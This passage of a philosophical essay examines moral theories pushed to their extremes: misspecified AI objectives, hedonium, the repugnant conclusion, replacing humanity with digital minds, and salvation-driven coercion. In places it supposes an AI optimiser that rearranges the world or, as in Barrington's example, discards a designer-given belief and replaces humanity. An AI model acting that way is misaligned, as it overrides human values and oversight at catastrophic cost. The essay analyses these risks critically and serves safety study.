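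*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. This is because, if any omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

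Low levels of the omitted attributes need not be disastrous, since the person may gain more from the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which they are. With B in the place of the person's values and A in the place of the robot's objective, the conditions are these:

- B's followers want more of every attribute, and A's theory leaves out at least one.
- All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.
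- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad by B's standard.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage.
- The optimiser pursues A's objective as far as it will go.

Under these conditions, fully optimising A eventually pushes B's score below any chosen level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The third condition is the hardest to judge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if each attribute's benefit, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute becomes plentiful, and if some technical assumptions about how benefits and costs add up also hold. A believer who enjoys pleasure but would gain almost nothing from a thousandth feast meets the requirement of shrinking benefit. If she instead gained half a point from every unit of bliss, however much she already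 had, she would not meet it, and in the example with 1,000 units she would score 500 and be far better off than she is now, even with no monasteries.

The theorem applies even if nobody dislikes what A's followers want. An environmentalist who values wild rivers for their own sake may be pleased that people are happy, and a utilitarian who wants as many happy people as possible may enjoy a river. They conflict because farms and cities need the valley. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify ways to avoid the harm. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any improvement in its objective benefits the person. The person can also gain if they can change the objective at regular intervals and the robot changes the world slowly and without waste. In the example, an optimiser who had to spare the hospitals and monasteries would leave B's score at 90, but followers of B would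 still miss more than 90 per cent of what they could have had.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable AI systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. They count a result as a catastrophe if it falls below a safety threshold, which can be as high as the value of the world before deployment. Their main theorem is that, under certain conditions, such a system will avoid catastrophe only if its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what its designer wants. Any particular good outcome will probably be unattainable, so the objective has to identify a vast number of good alternatives. They compare a robot that moves at random, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal, which rearranges the world.

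If this applied to moral theories, the agreement described in the previous section would offer followers of B very little protection, because even thousands of shared verdicts about theft and promises would give little information about how B ranks billions of unfamiliar worlds. But the main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. An extension allows for groups of similar outcomes but still assumes no connection between the groups. Moral theories are more orderly than this. Anyone who knows that a hedonist counts only pleasure can predict her verdict on worlds nobody has yet imagined. The theorem therefore probably exaggerates how far apart two theories with similar principles would be.

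Marklund and colleagues also prove that optimising some objectives with very little information can improve on the starting point if the optimisation is weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. It resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that a goal can improve under mild selection and decline under strict selection.

Through competition alone, B's followers can lose at most what they already have, which is 90 points in the example. They can lose far more if they think what A's followers want is bad in itself. If they counted each unit used for bliss as minus 1, they would score A's ideal world at minus 1,000 with a thousand units and minus a million with a million. Alexander's two kinds of utilitarian, who disagree about creating people, are opposed in this way.

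The believer's horror at a universe of euphoric tissue is harder to classify. If she objects because the tissue has replaced everyone who could pray, this is a case of competition, and an optimiser could avoid harming her by sparing the Earth and using only lifeless planets. But if she thinks drugged ecstasy is itself an offence against God, every additional planet converted to tissue makes things worse.

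## Utilitarianism taken to its limit

Classical utilitarianism is easier to push to its limit than most moral theories, because it consists of a few claims that are clear enough to calculate with. An optimiser who follows it believes that:

- welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them, is the only thing that makes an outcome good;
- welfare consists of pleasure and freedom from pain;
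- the value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare, whoever they are;
- more is always better, with no upper limit;
- the right act is the one with the best outcome.

Each strange world below depends on particular claims in this list. Many utilitarians reject at least one of these claims, but doing so often avoids one strange world and leads to another.

### Pleasure as the only good

"Hedonium" is an informal name for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources it uses. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described how an AI system with the goal of maximising pleasure might save resources by simulating only the parts of a mind that generate pleasure, leaving out memory, perception and language. If pleasure is the only good, those faculties are valuable only as a means to it, and they waste resources once pleasure can be produced more efficiently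 without them. Alexander's rats on heroin would also be inefficient, because a rat uses much of its energy to keep warm. Since more pleasure is always better, the optimiser continues until it runs out of matter.

Nobody knows whether such simple matter would feel anything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider how welfare might depend on the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build the mind, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the greatest total, while if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. They think it would be a surprising coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. So a hedonist can be certain of her theory without knowing what her ideal world would look like.

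Objective-list theorists, who value knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure, would find almost nothing of value in hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow as people do. They add that a hedonist could object to a future of friendship, art and discovery, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss. Someone who believes that creatures exist to know and love God would object that hedonium can do neither. A rights theorist would forbid anyone to turn people or their property into hedonium, but making it on a lifeless planet that nobody owns would violate no one's rights.

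Utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied preferences also face an extreme case. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone could design minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Philosophers sometimes exclude unreasonable desires, like that of a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. But a designer could instead give the minds desires for love and knowledge and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources. If the minds that desire stars have no feelings and the hedonium has no desires, preference utilitarians and hedonistic utilitarians will each think the other's ideal world worthless.

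Objective-list views do not guarantee a human future either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring and have more and deeper friendships than any human could.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument against hedonism. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was all really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of participants refused when Dan Weijers tested Nozick's version, as did 71 per cent of those given a shorter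 version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a 2010 study of philosophy students. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He apologises and explains that your whole life has been a computer program, then asks if you would like to be unplugged. The students received different information about the life waiting for them:

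| Real life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| No information | 46% |
| Only that it is nothing like the life they know | 59% |

De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they are used to, real or not, and he defends this explanation again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent who would leave in the prison version, but this is weak evidence, because nearly anyone would avoid prison. The millionaire version is stronger evidence, because half the students turned down both reality and a fortune. Basil Smith, whose argument *Experience machine experiments* takes up, suggested that people have a rational motive for staying, because they want to keep their existing relationships.

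Other versions also weaken Nozick's argument. Weijers asked participants to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there, and 55 per cent chose the machine. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. However, the pill changes only how people feel, so accepting it does not mean giving up contact with reality. About a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's study also gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, such as a fear that it would break down. These results make it hard to treat the usual refusal as a refutation of hedonism, but they don't establish hedonism either, since close to half of the participants still chose reality in the version with the stranger.

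The experience machine tests what is good for one person, but a utilitarian has to consider everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she would normally stay outside, because she could produce more happiness by persuading two other people to plug in. With enough power she would not need to persuade them, and Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) remark in *Population ethical intuitions* that a hedonistic utilitarian would force people into the machine against their will. A rights theorist would let volunteers enter but forbid the use of force. A religious believer could still pray inside, but she could not feed the hungry, because the beggars she met there would not exist.

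### The utility monster

Maximising total welfare usually favours sharing, because a loaf of bread does more good for a hungry person than for someone who has just eaten. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagined an exception, a "utility monster" that gains far more from resources than other people lose by giving them up. He objected that utilitarianism would require everyone else to be sacrificed to it.

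The monster does not need to gain much more than anyone else. Suppose that 1,000 people live on 1,000 daily rations, and that each ration gives a person 5 units of welfare, counting everything that staying alive makes possible. The monster gets 6 units from every ration, no matter how many it has already eaten. If the people eat, the total is 5,000. If the monster eats everything, the total is 6,000, so a strict utilitarian lets the people starve. This result comes from summing welfare without limiting how much one being can have, and does not depend on hedonism.

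An objective-list view of welfare does not protect the starving, because it describes what is good for someone but not how to distribute it. A utility monster could gain knowledge instead of pleasure from every ration. A rights theorist would say that the rations belong to the people who earned them, and many religious believers would say that everyone has equal worth before God, regardless of how much they enjoy food.

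Shulman and Bostrom argue that most people who reject utilitarianism still face a milder form of the problem. Suppose a state pays a basic income to everyone, including large numbers of conscious digital minds that are cheap to run. If it pays everyone the same amount, each payment may be less than a human needs to survive. If it spends the money where it does the most good, it may have to choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human. Either policy could leave humans in serious trouble, even though nobody has stolen from them.

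### The repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), doubted that anyone could really imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life. There is no such difficulty in imagining millions of times more people. Take a world of 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 100, and compare it with a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each:

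$$10\text{ billion} \times 100 = 1\text{ trillion} = 10\text{ trillion} \times 0.1$$

The two worlds have equal total welfare when the larger population reaches 10 trillion. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by their summed welfare, so under it the larger world is better with even one more person. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

The Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about which of two worlds is better, and a total utilitarian with great power would not necessarily create the more populous one. Suppose she has 20,200 units of resources. A life barely worth living, with a welfare of 1, takes 1.01 units, most of which go to keeping the person alive. A decent life, with a welfare of 10, takes 2 units, and a magnificent one, with a welfare of 100, takes 101. She could create 20,000 lives barely worth living or 200 magnificent ones, for a total welfare of 20,000 either way. But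 she would instead create 10,100 decent lives, for a total of 101,000. She would create a vast population with lives barely worth living only if that produced the most welfare from her resources.

Utilitarians can avoid the repugnant conclusion in several ways. The average view ranks populations by their average welfare, which puts the 10 billion first. But it also implies that adding people in slightly less severe agony improves a world where everyone is in agony. Critical-level views subtract a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the critical level is 1, the 10 billion score 990 billion, while 11 trillion people at 0.1 score minus 9.9 trillion. On this view, the larger world is worse than having no people at all, although everyone in it is glad to be alive. Total utilitarians prefer it to the world of 10 billion, so the two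 kinds of utilitarian disagree as sharply as any two theories in Alexander's essay.

Parfit later suggested another objection, close to an objective-list view, that the larger world has lost the best things in life. He imagined its people listening to Muzak instead of Mozart and living on potatoes. Religious believers may be divided, since some regard each new life as a gift from God and might welcome trillions of them. A rights theorist may have no complaint, because nobody in either world has been robbed or coerced.

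Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants to study how ordinary people judge such cases. In one, they analysed 461 Americans' answers about which of two civilisations would be better. Some of these participants compared happy populations, and one of the two civilisations always had 1,000 people at level 100, the best bliss imaginable. On average, they preferred 100,000 people at level 90 to this civilisation and were roughly undecided about 100,000 at level 70. But they preferred the 1,000 people to a billion at level 50, although the billion had 500,000 times as much total welfare. People gave more weight to total welfare when the researchers told them to think carefully instead of following their first reaction.

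Nobody in these experiments compared lives barely worth living with excellent ones. Caviola and colleagues infer from people's rejection of a much milder version that they would also reject the repugnant conclusion. It is also unclear how well participants understood the scale. The researchers excluded 159 people who could not correctly say what level 0 felt like, 96 of whom thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Someone who makes that mistake will imagine a life at 0.1 as miserable, which would explain much of the repugnance. In a separate experiment, only about a third of the participants who judged happy populations could work out a population's total happiness. In his summary of two reviews he helped to commission, Reinstein called the study "a strong start" that needs further work.

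The average view matched participants' judgments well in these experiments, even where philosophers think it is plainly wrong. Participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at minus 100, the worst suffering imaginable, and another 1,000 at minus 90 over a world with only the first 1,000.

Michael Huemer defended the repugnant conclusion in a 2008 article, *In Defence of Repugnance*. His best-known argument compares three worlds:

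| World | Population | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same people at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | All 100 million people at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in A+ and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has higher total and average welfare and no inequality. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Repeating the argument with larger populations leads to the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who wants to avoid it must reject one of these steps. They might deny, for example, that adding people with poor but worthwhile lives is harmless. Huemer also argued that people's intuitions about such cases are unreliable because people cannot grasp very large numbers.

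In a 2021 statement, Stéphane Zuber and 28 colleagues agreed that a theory may be acceptable even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, partly because philosophers have proved that no theory of population can satisfy every requirement that seems obvious. Not all of them accepted the conclusion itself. On their view, implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to rule out total utilitarianism, but the resulting world may still be bad by the standards of other theories.

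### Replacing humanity

If another being can turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans, a total utilitarian has a reason to prefer that being. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a super-beneficiary and describe nine ways in which digital minds could become one. Digital minds might, for example, need less energy than humans. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware might also fit thousands of years of experience into a single calendar year.

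Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters that much. A designer could give a digital mind pleasures as strong as the worst pains. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the paper conflates one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so together. Total utilitarians can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone who thinks that numbers alone should not decide who gets help.

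Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argued that humanity should arrange its own extinction. He did not assume utilitarianism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to make artificial creatures with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, love and a sense of humour.
2. These creatures could have much better lives than humans, without ageing, cruelty or hopeless desires, and could use fewer resources.
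3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Humanity could die out in comfort, with each generation smaller than the last.
5. So it would be good for humans to give way to artificial successors.

Shiller ruled out force and suicide and left open whether anyone has a duty to take part. A rights theorist could therefore accept his proposal if everyone agreed to it. An objective-list theorist might point out that struggle and imperfection give human lives some of their value. Shiller replied that artificial creatures could have as many imperfections as were good for them, and that human beings are unlikely to have exactly the right number by luck. He also allowed that small human communities might survive for the sake of variety. Many Jews, Christians and Muslims would object that God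 gave human beings a particular place in creation, and this objection would stand whatever traits a successor had.

People can resist the third step by adopting the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. On this view, we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and we have a reason not to if they would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. Caviola and colleagues found little public support for Narveson's view. In experiments with 157 and 369 people, participants thought that adding a happy person to the world was good, and about as good as adding an equally unhappy person was bad.

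A strict utilitarian would not accept Shiller's restrictions. Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that humans should hand over all their resources and "let humanity perish" when humans are no longer useful. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, gives an example where the resources that make a hundred humans happy could make a million super-beneficiaries ten times happier, producing 100,000 times as much welfare. He thinks an absolute ban on killing would protect humans better than denying that the new world contained more value.

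### Negative utilitarianism

Some utilitarians believe that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Strict negative utilitarians go further and rank worlds only by how much suffering they contain. R. N. Smart objected in a 1958 article that this view would oblige a ruler to use a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, since everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying. Philosophers have called this ruler the benevolent world-exploder. A classical utilitarian would consider his act harmful if life would otherwise have contained more happiness than suffering. A rights theorist would call it murder, and an objective-list theorist would object to the loss of every good thing in the world. A religious believer would add that the ruler had destroyed what God made.

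A classical utilitarian would object more to a negative utilitarian's ideal world than the other way round. A strict negative utilitarian would consider a universe of hedonium perfect if it contained no suffering, and exactly as good as an empty universe. A classical utilitarian would think the empty universe had lost everything of value.

Simon Knutsson, in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019), replied that traditional utilitarians have no right to use Smart's objection, because their own theory has a similar result. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare was slightly higher, traditional utilitarianism would say that she should, even if the victims already lived in a paradise with no suffering. Knutsson's reply works well against traditional utilitarians, but it does not help either theory against someone who thinks that killing everyone is wrong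 for other reasons. In practice, the strict negative utilitarian needs only the weapon, while the traditional utilitarian also needs something better to put in humanity's place, unless she expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness.

The public's views lie between classical and negative utilitarianism. Caviola and colleagues asked 139 people what percentage of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence, if the happiness and suffering were equally intense. The average answer was about 62 per cent, although the most common was 51, as classical utilitarianism implies. Another group, told that the suffering was like torture and the happiness like falling in love, gave an average of about 76 per cent. These answers offer little support for the world-exploder, since a strict negative utilitarian would reject even a population that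 was 99 per cent happy.

### Respect for rights as a practical rule

Utilitarians often reply that they would do none of these things in practice. A person who kills or coerces others for the general good will probably misjudge the consequences, provoke resistance and destroy the trust everyone depends on. Mill and Hare thought that people do more good by keeping firm rules. This is a good answer to the charge that ordinary utilitarians are dangerous. The question here is whether it still works for someone with unlimited power.

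Several utilitarian reasons for respecting people's lives and property disappear when an optimiser is powerful enough. Nobody can punish or resist her, and she doesn't need anyone's trust. Respecting property normally encourages people to work and trade, but that no longer matters if machines can do everything better. Killing people might still frighten the survivors, but that reason disappears too if she kills everyone.

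Despite her power, she might wrongly believe that hedonium feels bliss, and destroy humanity for nothing. This gives her a strong reason to investigate first, especially since a delay of a few centuries would sacrifice very little welfare, but not to spare people for ever, or even until she is certain. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that hedonium is conscious, and that turning the Earth into it would produce 1,000 times as much welfare as leaving the Earth alone. The expected gain is still 990 times what she would lose, so someone who maximises expected welfare would take the gamble.

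The defence is stronger if she needed other people's help to get her power, and they would have given it only if they could rely on her to respect their rights later. As a utilitarian, she might then have had good reason to accept limits that she could not remove afterwards. But these limits would protect people only if someone could still enforce them, in which case her power is not unlimited, or if she had come to care about keeping her word for its own sake.

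Barrington argues that if an AI system spares humans only because its designers gave it the false belief that humans are more valuable than any super-beneficiaries, it may find evidence against that belief and abandon it. A system with an absolute duty not to kill can accept that replacing humanity would be better and still refuse to do it. A person can hold the same duty, but a utilitarian who keeps it when she is sure that breaking it would do more good has accepted a side constraint, a limit on her actions that does not depend on their results.

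## Religious ethics taken to its limit

Alexander's jewelled cubes come from Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. In chapter 21, a visionary named John sees a new Jerusalem descend from heaven, and an angel measures it with a golden rod. The city is 12,000 stadia, or about 2,200 kilometres, long, wide and high. Its wall is jasper, each of its gates is a single pearl, and twelve kinds of precious stone decorate its foundations. The songs of praise come from chapter 4, where four winged creatures covered in eyes surround God's throne and repeat "Holy, holy, holy" day and night.

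On Slate Star Codex, Alexander combines these scenes and leaves out much of John's description. The creatures that never stop singing are not human. The people in the city no longer suffer pain, grief or death, kings bring their treasures through gates that never close, and the leaves of a tree heal the nations. The city is a cube, like the innermost room of Solomon's temple, and it needs no temple of its own because God is present everywhere in it. No human builds the city, so Revelation is little evidence of what a believer with enormous power would do. Believers who treated one religious aim, saving souls, as more important than anything else are better evidence.

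### Infinite stakes

Many Christians and Muslims have believed that each person will spend eternity either in bliss with God or in torment. Suppose that a ruler can raise a subject's chance of salvation by some amount *p*, at a cost of *C* in earthly suffering. If salvation is worth *S* on the same scale, the ruler does more good than harm whenever

$$p \times S > C$$

If a soul is worth a million points and the ruler's method does 1,000 points of harm, the method must raise the chance of salvation by more than one in a thousand to be justified. If a soul has infinite value, any increase in that chance justifies any finite amount of suffering.

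Infinite values also make it hard for the ruler to choose between methods, because one per cent of infinity is as large as 90 per cent of it. A method that will almost certainly fail therefore has the same expected value as one that will probably work. He can avoid this by comparing chances of salvation first and considering earthly goods only to break ties. But ties will be rare, since nearly everything people do might affect somebody's faith a little. Medicine and friendship would then matter almost entirely for their effect on faith.

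John Henry Newman, a nineteenth-century English theologian who became a cardinal, accepted what he described as the Catholic Church's view that it would be better for everyone on earth to starve to death in agony than for one person to tell one deliberate lie, even a harmless one. A hedonist would rank those outcomes the other way round. Newman was comparing two evils, though, and did not propose that anyone cause mass starvation to prevent a lie.

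Someone who did act on such comparisons could justify acts as terrible as killing children. According to Catholic doctrine, a baptised child who dies before she is old enough to sin goes to heaven, whereas a child who grows up may lose her faith. If the only aim is to get souls into heaven, the safest course is to baptise every child and kill her at once, which the rest of Christian morality forbids.

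Someone who gives salvation infinite value can reach alarming conclusions with only a provincial governor's powers, because infinite value outweighs any finite harm. A utilitarian needs vast resources before her theory recommends turning planets into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

### Coercion to save souls

Augustine was a bishop in Roman North Africa, where the Donatists had broken away from the Catholics over the ordination of a bishop of Carthage. In 392 he promised that his side would not appeal to people's fear of the civil power, according to an introduction to his letters on the website Fish Eaters. He later changed his mind, partly because he saw imperial laws bring his home town over to the Catholic side.

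In 408, Augustine wrote *Letter 93* to Vincentius, the leader of a small Donatist group, defending the laws that punished Donatists with fines and exile. He compared them to tying down a man who is delirious with fever and about to run to his death. The man resents the restraint but is grateful when he recovers, and Augustine argued that leaving him alone would be crueler. He also cited a parable in which a host tells his servants to compel people to come to his feast, and the conversion of Paul, whom Christ threw to the ground and blinded.

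Augustine expected fear to break a habit or make people examine arguments they had been content to ignore, but he did not think it could make anyone believe. He said that fear without teaching would look like tyranny. He wrote that the important question is whether people are being forced towards something good or bad. He reported that many former Donatists now thanked God for the laws. This is weak evidence, since converts who had faced fines and exile had good reason to say so, and he did not quote those who had refused.

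In *Letter 185*, Augustine explained to a Roman officer named Boniface why the stakes justified coercing the Donatists. He argued that people go to great trouble to heal a horse that bites and kicks them, so they should not abandon a fellow human being who might "perish everlastingly". The wicked persecute out of anger, he wrote, but the Church does so "in the spirit of love". He nevertheless asked officials not to execute Donatists. His concern for souls gave him a reason to spare their lives, since a dead man cannot repent.

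Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae* that heretics deserve death even more than forgers do. Rulers executed people who forged money, and he thought corrupting the faith that gives life to the soul was much worse than corrupting the money that supports the body. Out of mercy, he wrote, the Church should first warn a heretic twice. If he stays obstinate, it should give up hope of converting him and, for the salvation of others, hand him to the secular authorities for execution. Aquinas quoted Jerome's remark that the heretic Arius was a single spark in Alexandria that set the whole world on fire because nobody put it out in time.

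Both men cared most about eternal life, but Augustine was concerned mainly with the heretic's soul and Aquinas with everyone else's. In his next article, Aquinas considered heretics who repent, relapse and repent again. He held that the Church should give them penance, which can save their souls, but should not protect them from execution.

Some Christians argued that rulers should take Jewish children from their parents and baptise them, because the children were otherwise in danger of eternal death. An optimiser who cared only about salvation would have done so. Aquinas did not deny the danger, but he rejected the proposal because natural law puts a child in her parents' care, and nobody may break that law even to rescue her from eternal death.

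### Suicide by proxy

In early modern Germany and Scandinavia, some people who wanted to die committed murder so that the state would execute them. Stuart (2023), in *Suicide by Proxy in Early Modern Germany*, describes how they hoped to escape the damnation that awaited people who killed themselves. As historians reconstruct it, the reasoning went roughly like this:

1. People who kill themselves go to hell, because they have no time to repent.
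2. God forgives even a murderer who sincerely repents.
3. The state executes murderers, but a clergyman helps them to repent first.
4. So a person who wants to die can still reach heaven by committing a murder and repenting before the execution.
5. A young child is innocent and will go to heaven too.

By this reasoning, neither the killer nor the victim loses anything lasting. Central European History's *2007-2008 Hans Rosenberg Article Prize Laudatio* (2025), which honours an article by Stuart, notes that the killers and the popular writers who told their stories described the children as martyrs.

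Jeffrey Watt's review of Stuart's book gives a known total of about 400 cases, including close to 100 each in Lutheran Hamburg and Catholic Vienna. Most perpetrators were women, and they typically gave themselves up. For Copenhagen, Krogh (2020), in *Commentary on an article by Tine Reeh and Ralf Hemmingsen*, counts 83 killings, 46 attempts and 15 confessions to invented murders, but stresses that these figures are approximate. ScienceNordic's *Danes killed to get killed* reports his estimate of 1.5 killings per 100,000 people a year in Copenhagen, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 in Stockholm, 0.6 in Nuremberg and 0.4 to 0.5 in Hamburg.

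Krogh blames Lutheran teaching in particular. As Pieter Spierenburg summarises the explanation in a review of Krogh's book *A Lutheran Plague*, Lutheran pastors could promise a repentant murderer that he would go to heaven, while a Catholic expected to pass through purgatory first and a Calvinist thought a criminal was probably not among those God had chosen. The many cases in Catholic Vienna count against this explanation. Calvin's Geneva supports it, since Watt says no record survives of anybody there committing a crime in order to be executed.

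In Vienna, some suicidal people attacked crucifixes or consecrated hosts instead, and in six months of 1712 the authorities beheaded six women and one man for it. When officials began to imprison such offenders rather than execute them, suicidal people, who evidently knew the law, turned to murdering children.

The religious motive is harder to establish. In *Common Sense, No Magic*, Reeh and Hemmingsen (2018) examined the court records of 21 of Krogh's Copenhagen cases. They found a probable wish to die in only four, and nobody who had killed as a short cut to salvation. They attribute the other 17 killings to mental disorders. Krogh agrees that the records contain little about religion, but replies that judges had no reason to ask about it.

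Krogh and his critics disagree about Margrethe Christensdatter, who drowned a nine-year-old girl in 1741. She told the court that she had dreamed of killing someone and could not shake off the idea, and she firmly denied wanting to die. Krogh points out that this denial helped her avoid a more painful and shameful execution. A clergyman also recalled in his memoirs that she had visited him and other pastors because she was anxious about her salvation. The memoirs are good evidence of her anxiety, but they do not establish that she killed the girl to relieve it. Some other killers plainly did not follow the fifth step of the reasoning. According to Spierenburg, soldiers usually killed other soldiers or adult civilians, whose place in heaven was much less certain.

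In 1749 the Danish government ordered that people who murdered in order to be executed should suffer more before they died, and with less ceremony. High Court judges had warned that the solemn procession to the scaffold made the death look happy to crowds. The harsher penalties did little good, and ScienceNordic reports a belief that greater torment brought the condemned nearer to heaven. In 1757 Henrik Stampe, a legal adviser to the king, proposed that Denmark stop executing these murderers. Theologians, lawyers and the government rejected his idea at first because they believed that God required a life for a life. The king adopted it in 1767. These murderers now faced branding, hard labour and a yearly whipping, while other murderers could still be executed.

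The killings then faded away, which Krogh considers "rather solid proof" that the certainty of execution had attracted depressed people to murder. But the decline does not show whether these people feared hell or simply wanted someone else to end their lives. Watt reports that Stuart attributes much of the decline in Hamburg and Vienna to the removal of religious ritual from executions.

The killers sought only their own salvation. The Danish authorities were following a rule that they thought God demanded, to execute murderers, and they kept to it even when executions encouraged more murders. A government that cared only about reducing deaths would have changed the law sooner.

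### The possibility of hell

Sampson, in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, applies infinite stakes to people who are not religious. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money. Many of them give priority to the distant future, and so spend money on reducing small risks of human extinction. Sampson argues that they should also worry about the risk that trillions of people will go to hell:

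1. Extinction would be a finite loss, because the universe will eventually become lifeless anyway. Hell would go on for ever.
2. Hell is at least as probable as some of the disasters that effective altruists try to prevent. Sampson cites estimates for the next hundred years of one in 1,000 for a catastrophic nuclear war and one in a million for an asteroid impact.
3. So effective altruists should either help to save people from hell, perhaps by paying missionaries, or stop working on disasters that matter no more by their own standards.

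Sampson bases his probability of hell partly on the survey in which about 19 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards belief in God. If a third of these believe in hell, about 6 per cent of a sceptical profession does. As readers objected beneath his summary, the share of people who believe something is not the probability that it is true. One of them also doubted that Jesus taught eternal torment, since his "eternal punishment" may mean a final death. Sampson replies that a small chance of hell is enough for his argument, and that annihilation would still deprive people of infinite bliss.

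A harder problem is that several religions threaten unbelievers with hell. Sampson compares these religions to lottery tickets. One ticket gives you a one in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and another gives you a one in three chance. Both have infinite expected value, but Sampson argues that everyone would choose the second, so money should go mainly to the most probable religion. The comparison leaves out the possibility, noted by another reader, that converting people to the wrong religion may send them to hell. Each ticket would then carry a chance of infinite loss as well as infinite gain, so its expected value would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

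Another reader asked why Sampson stopped at the existing religions. Anyone can imagine a faith in which each sinner condemns infinitely many other people, and if the stakes decide the matter, that faith should come first. Sampson would say that its probability is too small to consider. That reply requires a minimum probability below which even infinite stakes do not count, and secular readers can then claim that the probability of hell falls below it. Sampson denies that his argument is fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of enormous value dominates a decision, because he does not think the probability of hell is tiny.

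### Buddhism and the end of sentient life

Buddhism raises a different worry, that its ideal world might have no one in it. Buddhists hold that ordinary existence is full of suffering, that craving keeps people trapped in a cycle of rebirth, and that nirvana ends both the suffering and the cycle. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, argued that people should remove suffering because it is suffering, no matter whose it is. If that is the whole aim, a world without sentient beings seems to achieve it perfectly, and a Buddhist with enough power would resemble the benevolent world-exploder.

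A story in the early Buddhist monastic code presents the idea that killing can set people free as a demon's lie. A group of monks meditated on the foulness of the body until they were so disgusted that they killed themselves or asked a man named Migalaṇḍika to kill them. He felt remorse until a spirit in the service of Māra, the tempter, told him that he was doing good by carrying across those who had not yet crossed. Encouraged, he killed as many as sixty monks in a day. When the Buddha found out, he forbade monks to kill a human being or to encourage anyone to die.

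Buddhists also have doctrinal reasons to reject the world-exploder's plan. They believe that death normally leads to rebirth, and according to one early scripture, when a world ends, most of its inhabitants are reborn in a higher realm. So destroying the Earth would only move the suffering elsewhere. The Buddha also named craving for non-existence as a cause of suffering.

Scholars of Buddhism disagree about how much its ethics has in common with utilitarianism. Charles Goodman, in *Consequences of Compassion* (2009), interprets it as a form of consequentialism that counts virtue and happiness as goods, so an empty world would lack something valuable. Damien Keown, in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992), compares it to Aristotle's ethics. On his reading, good actions do not get their value from their results alone. They express the wisdom and compassion of an enlightened person, who would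 not exterminate anybody.

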